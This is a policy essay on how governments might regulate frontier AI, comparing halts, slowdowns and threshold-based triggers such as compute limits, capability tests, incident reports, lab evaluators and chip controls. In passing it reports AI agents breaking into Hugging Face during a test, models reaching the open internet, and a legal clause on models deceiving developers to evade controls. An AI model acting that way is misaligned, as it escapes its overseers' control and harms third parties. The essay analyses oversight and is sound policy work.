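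This result depends on the assumption that the first set of rules doesn't affect the chance of a second set. Good reporting rules could make an alarm more likely, while a weak law could persuade legislators that they had already dealt with the problem. The model also overstates the benefits of waiting, because it assumes that late rules always work.

### Halting before anyone sees the danger

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the race to superintelligence now, through an international treaty. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, leaving no engineers to learn from the failure as they normally would. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money until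 the last one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the last. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, governments would gain nothing by waiting for a clearer signal.

Under a halt, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections could leak sensitive information, and patients would wait longer for any treatments that AI might help discover. Suppose a halt has a cost of 8 in the model and works 90% of the time. At p = 0.1, its total cost is 9, compared with 6 for the lighter early rules. At p = 0.5, it is 13, compared with 26 for the lighter rules. The halt is the better choice once p is above about 0.18. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain, so a halt looks clearly right to them, but someone who puts the chance at a few per cent can reasonably reject it.

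The 90% is also open to question because authoritarian states might not join a halt. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for opposing a halt, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi points out that the argument about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a halt that leaves out China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. Without an answer, it is hard to tell whether Amodei objects to the halt itself or only doubts that countries would agree to one.

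### Slowing down by agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) instead proposes slowing development while companies keep working. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

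This is a good argument about research, but it leaves out what governments could have done with the time. The EU took more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release to gain its powers over general-purpose models. A pause in 2023 would have let legislators catch up a little, even if alignment researchers had gained nothing from it.

Amodei's proposals have also changed faster than Congress can legislate. In June 2026 he wanted the government to regulate AI models much as it regulates aeroplanes, with compulsory tests and the power to block a release. He thought stricter measures might become necessary but wanted to wait for more evidence. By September, faster progress over the summer and the Hugging Face break-in had led him to call for a slowdown. By November he wanted a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Congress had not passed even the June proposals. His policy of waiting until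 a danger is clear and then writing a precise rule works only if Congress can act within months.

His November proposals would at least apply earlier in a model's life. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Authorities could stop training as well as deployment. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than earlier ones to help improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

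Suppose a company takes four months to develop each new leading model and uses it for research as soon as it is ready. If work on the successor stopped completely for 90 days, the cycle would stretch to about seven months. In practice, researchers could keep using the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

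The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants companies to agree on standards while legislators work, because laws take time. But he concedes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support, so the voluntary route depends partly on the slow one. thezvi doubts that risk reports and audits will do much even if a law requires them, since a company could satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. If such gaming is common, e is lower than the text of a law would suggest.

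The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040* presents the group's recommendation, called Plan A, as a fictional history of the next 14 years. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready. Rodriguez and Cox note that even on this slower path, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

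Plan A still relies on warnings. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that several "Mythos moments" convince the American government that events are getting out of control. Analysts in the story repeatedly say that China would carry on if America slowed down alone, which is why the plan needs a treaty. But governments remained divided about what to do after the real alarms of 2026, so a plan that waits for a few more alarms could start late.

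Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American rules should come first, because they would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He also expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody intervenes, which would leave less time for negotiations than the scenario allows.

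A breakthrough could also defeat the plan by producing a learning method that works on modest hardware. One reader of *AI 2040* argued that controls on large data centres won't be enough if researchers publish such a method, and he wanted legal limits on publishing these discoveries. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, much as Gundlach and colleagues estimated. A third pointed out that Plan A does try to slow research on algorithms. But limits on publication might not keep a treaty stable, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew a very efficient method, each could run it without the other finding out.

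### Treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose building policy around superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners had to redesign their factories around electric power before they saw much gain in productivity, which took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

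Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be cautious about new software. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore expect even a sudden laboratory breakthrough to take a long time to have large effects, so governments could regulate each dangerous use as it appeared. They give the trading curbs after the Flash Crash as an example.

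They fear that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. In the decision model, resilience lowers L, so it helps whether or not an alarm comes. If it cut L from 100 to 60, the expected loss would fall from 6 to 4 for acting now and from 8.02 to 4.82 for waiting with unreliable alarms.

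Their timetable depends on the claim that risks come mainly from the use of AI in the wider world rather than from its development. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, because it happened during a test. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories is also poor evidence of how quickly AI companies will adopt AI, because they can use their own models as soon as they have trained them. Resilience would limit the damage from another such break-in, but it can't help people recover from the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

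## Rules that take effect when a threshold is crossed

Governments that doubt they will agree on a warning when it comes can agree on a response beforehand. They can write into law a trigger, or threshold at which a stated duty or measure takes effect. Grace proposed this sort of alarm. A trigger is useful only if it is based on something that changes before superintelligence arrives and someone has the power to enforce the response.

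A trigger that works well when progress comes from scaling may fail if a large company makes a breakthrough in private. A trigger that would detect that company's breakthrough may still miss one made by a small group with a new method and a hundred chips.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU, California and New York all base their thresholds on training compute, and the EU's is the lowest. Under the AI Act as amended to July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*).

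The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer above it must publish basic information about a new model by the time of release and report critical safety incidents. A developer whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

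The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and imposes similar duties, but gives developers less time to report incidents. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. None of the three laws requires developers to stop training when they cross the compute threshold.

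### Why compute suits scaling

A developer can work out before a run starts how much compute it will use. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold for data centres as well as models, at 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 advanced chips. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, a data centre of that size would perform 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in 29 days. A company planning a three-month run there would know from the start that it would cross both thresholds.

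The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act's recitals rely on the fact that developers have to allocate compute well in advance. California's definition likewise covers a developer that has begun training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. Regulators can therefore know about a model before anyone can test the finished version. If progress comes from scaling, they can also roughly estimate how good it will be.

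Compute is also an easy way to choose which models to examine. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 30 of them exceed the compute threshold. If each model takes a week or two to test, one team could examine all 30 within the year. Testing all 1,000 would take about 30 teams.

Early warning is less useful if a developer's legal duties don't begin until later. In California, a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a particular model until the model is released. Officials may receive summaries of the risks from internal use sooner, but these normally arrive every three months. At the latest pace measured by METR, the time horizon nearly doubles in that time.

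### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold reduction takes ln 10 / ln g years. At a threefold improvement a year, what takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years. At a sixfold improvement, the same reduction takes 1.3 years. The estimates of yearly progress described earlier range from 1.6-fold to tenfold, so a tenfold reduction could take from one to five years.

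Compute also gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $500 million and compute per dollar rises by 50% each year. After 2.1 years, an equally capable model would cost about $21 million to train. Many more organisations could afford to train one, and their models would be far below the thresholds in California and New York.

People who call a threshold outdated can want opposite changes. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's number dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Someone who wants to regulate only the leading models would raise the number, because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. The same number can't also catch every model with a particular dangerous ability for long, because that ability takes less and less compute to reach,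 so someone with that aim would lower it.

From January 2027, California's law requires a state department to recommend each year how to update the law's definitions so that they apply to the most advanced models. The state's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law.

The AI Act requires the Commission to change its threshold when necessary. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July text.

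A threshold may erode more slowly for small developers than these calculations imply. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable inventions save a larger share of compute in large training runs. Suppose a year's inventions cut the compute needed threefold for a company training at 10^26 FLOP, but only 1.5-fold for a developer training at a hundredth of that scale. At those rates, the large company would reach a tenfold saving after 2.1 years and the small developer after 5.7. But a small developer that trains on a larger model's outputs could catch up much sooner, so legislators shouldn't count on the delay.

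### What training compute leaves out

Caputo's more basic objection is that these laws assume pre-training is the main source of progress. He doubted that the AI Act's wording about cumulative training compute would cover the methods behind reasoning models. He also expected the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumed" suggests, because the EU's AI Office doesn't have the staff to evaluate every model that might qualify.

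Caputo also worries that regulators would no longer have a short list of companies to watch. If larger pre-training runs stopped improving models much, the leaders would need fewer new chips, and smaller companies could buy enough to catch up. Many firms would then be trying different approaches to the next advance. He suggests that officials could follow the main lines of research instead of every company, since there will probably be fewer lines of research than companies.

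The laws in California and New York address part of his objection, because they count compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training. This matters if SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI made 18 months of gains without a new pre-trained model. But neither law counts the compute people use to run the finished model.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They can also cite Caputo's own point that new methods tend to need a lot of compute too, whether to generate training data, let models reason for longer or automate research. He therefore suggests counting all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would report customers whose use of a model passed a set level above its training compute. He admits that this would be more intrusive, because somebody would have to find out what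 the compute was for. It would also fail if dangerous uses needed no more compute than ordinary ones.

The defenders' argument holds as long as progress comes from scaling. After a breakthrough, whether a model crossed the thresholds would depend on how efficient the first versions were. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP for a human-level system is 500 times below the EU's threshold. Even a run 300 times larger would use only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and no developer would have to notify anyone on the basis of compute. The Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that the model existed. The figure given by Byrnes's critic, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, is above all three thresholds.

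### If-then commitments

Companies and governments can also base a trigger on what a model can do. In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous ability, says how it will test for that ability, and promises specific safeguards if a model has it. For example, a company might promise that if a model can break into well-defended computer networks without help, the company won't release it to the public until it can reliably block requests for such attacks.

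Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most of the frameworks are voluntary. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year without waiting for proof of danger, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because testing and preparation take time. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 200 hours. The company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, it grows about 5.6-fold in those nine months, so the company should set its threshold at about 36 hours.

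A capability test works however the model was made, so it has an advantage over a compute threshold after a breakthrough. But an invention worth three years of progress would produce roughly ten doublings at once, and a model could go from well below 36 hours to far above 200 between tests. The alarm would then go off while the safeguards were still six months away, and safety would depend on whether the company held the model back.

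OpenAI's models went from "High" to "Critical", the top level on the company's scale for hacking ability, within seven months in 2026. OpenAI first treated a new model as High in February, as a precaution. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra and had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at Critical. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, and the version OpenAI released more widely refuses advanced hacking requests.

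The commitment changed what OpenAI released, but it still allowed the company to put a model at its highest level of danger on sale two days later, with restrictions. A company can also have a serious accident before a model crosses its highest threshold, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face about seven weeks earlier.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, and none would if the leaders were close together.

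### Who judges and who can compel

A company usually chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may lose a great deal of money if it decides that the model has. The choice of judge can matter even if the company is honest. For example, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had passed the twofold test for faster research.

State law makes company promises partly enforceable. If a large developer breaks its own safety framework or otherwise violates the law, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California has the same rule on changes, so a company could make a change like Anthropic's without breaking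 either state's rule.

The AI Office has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the European Commission, it can also demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation.

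The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, which is sensible for routine compliance but could waste time in an emergency. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

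The EU's powers may also reach models that companies keep to themselves. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they never released it. This matters for breakthroughs because a company could use a new kind of model for research long before selling it.

### Rules based on a developer's size

Legislators can also attach duties to the company instead of the model. California and New York use revenue thresholds, and Illinois's SB 315, under which audits of AI developers begin in 2028, also takes a developer's size into account. A regulator can check revenue more easily than a claim about an algorithm. A company's size also changes less than its technology, so a company that replaces its language models with something else stays under the rules.

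California and New York lose much of this benefit because their size rule applies only to developers that have also passed 10^26 FLOP. A company with $10 billion in revenue that had never trained a model above that threshold could build a very efficient model without having any duties under either law. A rule based on size alone would cover that company, but it would need another way to exclude large companies that do no advanced AI research.

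A small group would escape in either case. Suppose a well-funded start-up with no product makes the discovery in January 2027. It would have no revenue at first, and because both laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, even very high sales in 2027 would not make it a large developer until 2028, which could be too late on Byrnes's timetable. Legislators could base the threshold on research spending instead, which would cover well-funded start-ups but not a few researchers with borrowed chips.

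### Incident reports

A duty to report accidents does not require anyone to predict how AI will develop. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both require a developer to alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

However, the definitions are narrow, and most require death, injury or damage on a very large scale. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably count only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the break-in qualifies. The earlier signal in May, when models reached the open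 internet, would be even less likely to qualify.

A wider duty to report near misses would give more warning, as the history of Three Mile Island suggests. It would also produce more false alarms, and officials would need enough staff to tell a serious failure from a minor one.

Both states keep individual reports confidential. California will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more willing to report. But a confidential report cannot create common knowledge, so it is useful mainly if the officials who read it have the power to act.

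In principle, incident reporting should work as well after a breakthrough as before one. The current state laws lose part of this advantage because they require reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California merely encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. If Byrnes is right about compute, a small group could lose control of a human-level system and not be required by these laws to tell the state.

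### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders know least in the months between a private discovery and a public release. Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies would help then. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei also wants an exemption from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety, and that Europe had already put much of his plan into law in August 2025.

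Evaluators with full access could notice surprising results in small experiments or a sudden transfer of staff and chips to a new project. METR's work at Anthropic has shown how much such access can reveal. An evaluator might learn of a breakthrough within weeks, while the public might not learn of it for a year.

Evaluators' access can work as a trigger only if a rule specifies what must follow from their findings. A law could, for instance, require a company to inform the regulator within a week if evaluators confirm that a new method cuts training compute more than tenfold. Without such a rule, evaluators might see the danger but be unable to tell anyone, because their contracts would probably protect the company's secrets. Current arrangements are voluntary and still do not give evaluators full access.

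Evaluators can also only watch the laboratories they are in. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the decisive discovery happens at a company with evaluators, and an 80% chance that they recognise it if it does. They would then have a 48% chance of catching it. That could be well worth having, but better access at the same companies could never raise the figure above 60%.

### Limits on chips

Limits on chips restrict who can carry out a large training run, and records of chip sales can show who is preparing for one. Caputo describes an American rule from January 2025 that divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries could import at most 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met strict security conditions, and adversaries could buy practically none. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, though it kept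 other export controls.

Whether a limit on chips would work also depends on which estimate for a new method is right. At the speed assumed earlier, the 3 × 10^26 operations that Byrnes's critic suggests would take 50,000 chips nearly six months and 100 chips more than 200 years. In that case, a limit would keep small groups out and give inspectors a large installation to find. On Byrnes's figure, 100 chips would finish in six days, and no realistic treaty could keep track of every collection of chips that small.

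Even then, the group would need far more chips to run millions of copies. If it rented them, cloud companies could notice the demand and report it under a scheme like Caputo's. This signal would come late, or might not come at all if the system could break into other people's data centres.

Chip limits also become harder to enforce as technology changes. Caputo points to methods that make a training run harder to spot by spreading it over many places. He adds that a shift away from compute could help China, because its companies could compete through better methods and would have less need for the compute that American controls restrict. But if progress continues through scaling, a company still has to assemble a huge number of chips, and an agreement between governments could make that visible years before the resulting model exists.

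### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Scaling | Breakthrough at a large company | Breakthrough by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notice before training ends, if legislators update the number | Works only if the method needs a large run | Misses an efficient method |
| Capability tests | Work if the threshold is low enough and the judge is reliable | Detect the new ability, perhaps too late to prepare | Work only if the group tests its model |
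| Developer's size | Covers the leading companies | Covers the company, unless the law also requires a large run | Misses the group |
| Incident reports | Reveal failures, usually after harm | Reveal failures, usually after harm | Voluntary in California below 10^26 FLOP |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Early view of unreleased models | Best chance of early notice | No evaluators present |
| Limits on chips | Make large projects slower and easier to see | Little effect if the company already has enough chips | Little effect until the group needs many more |
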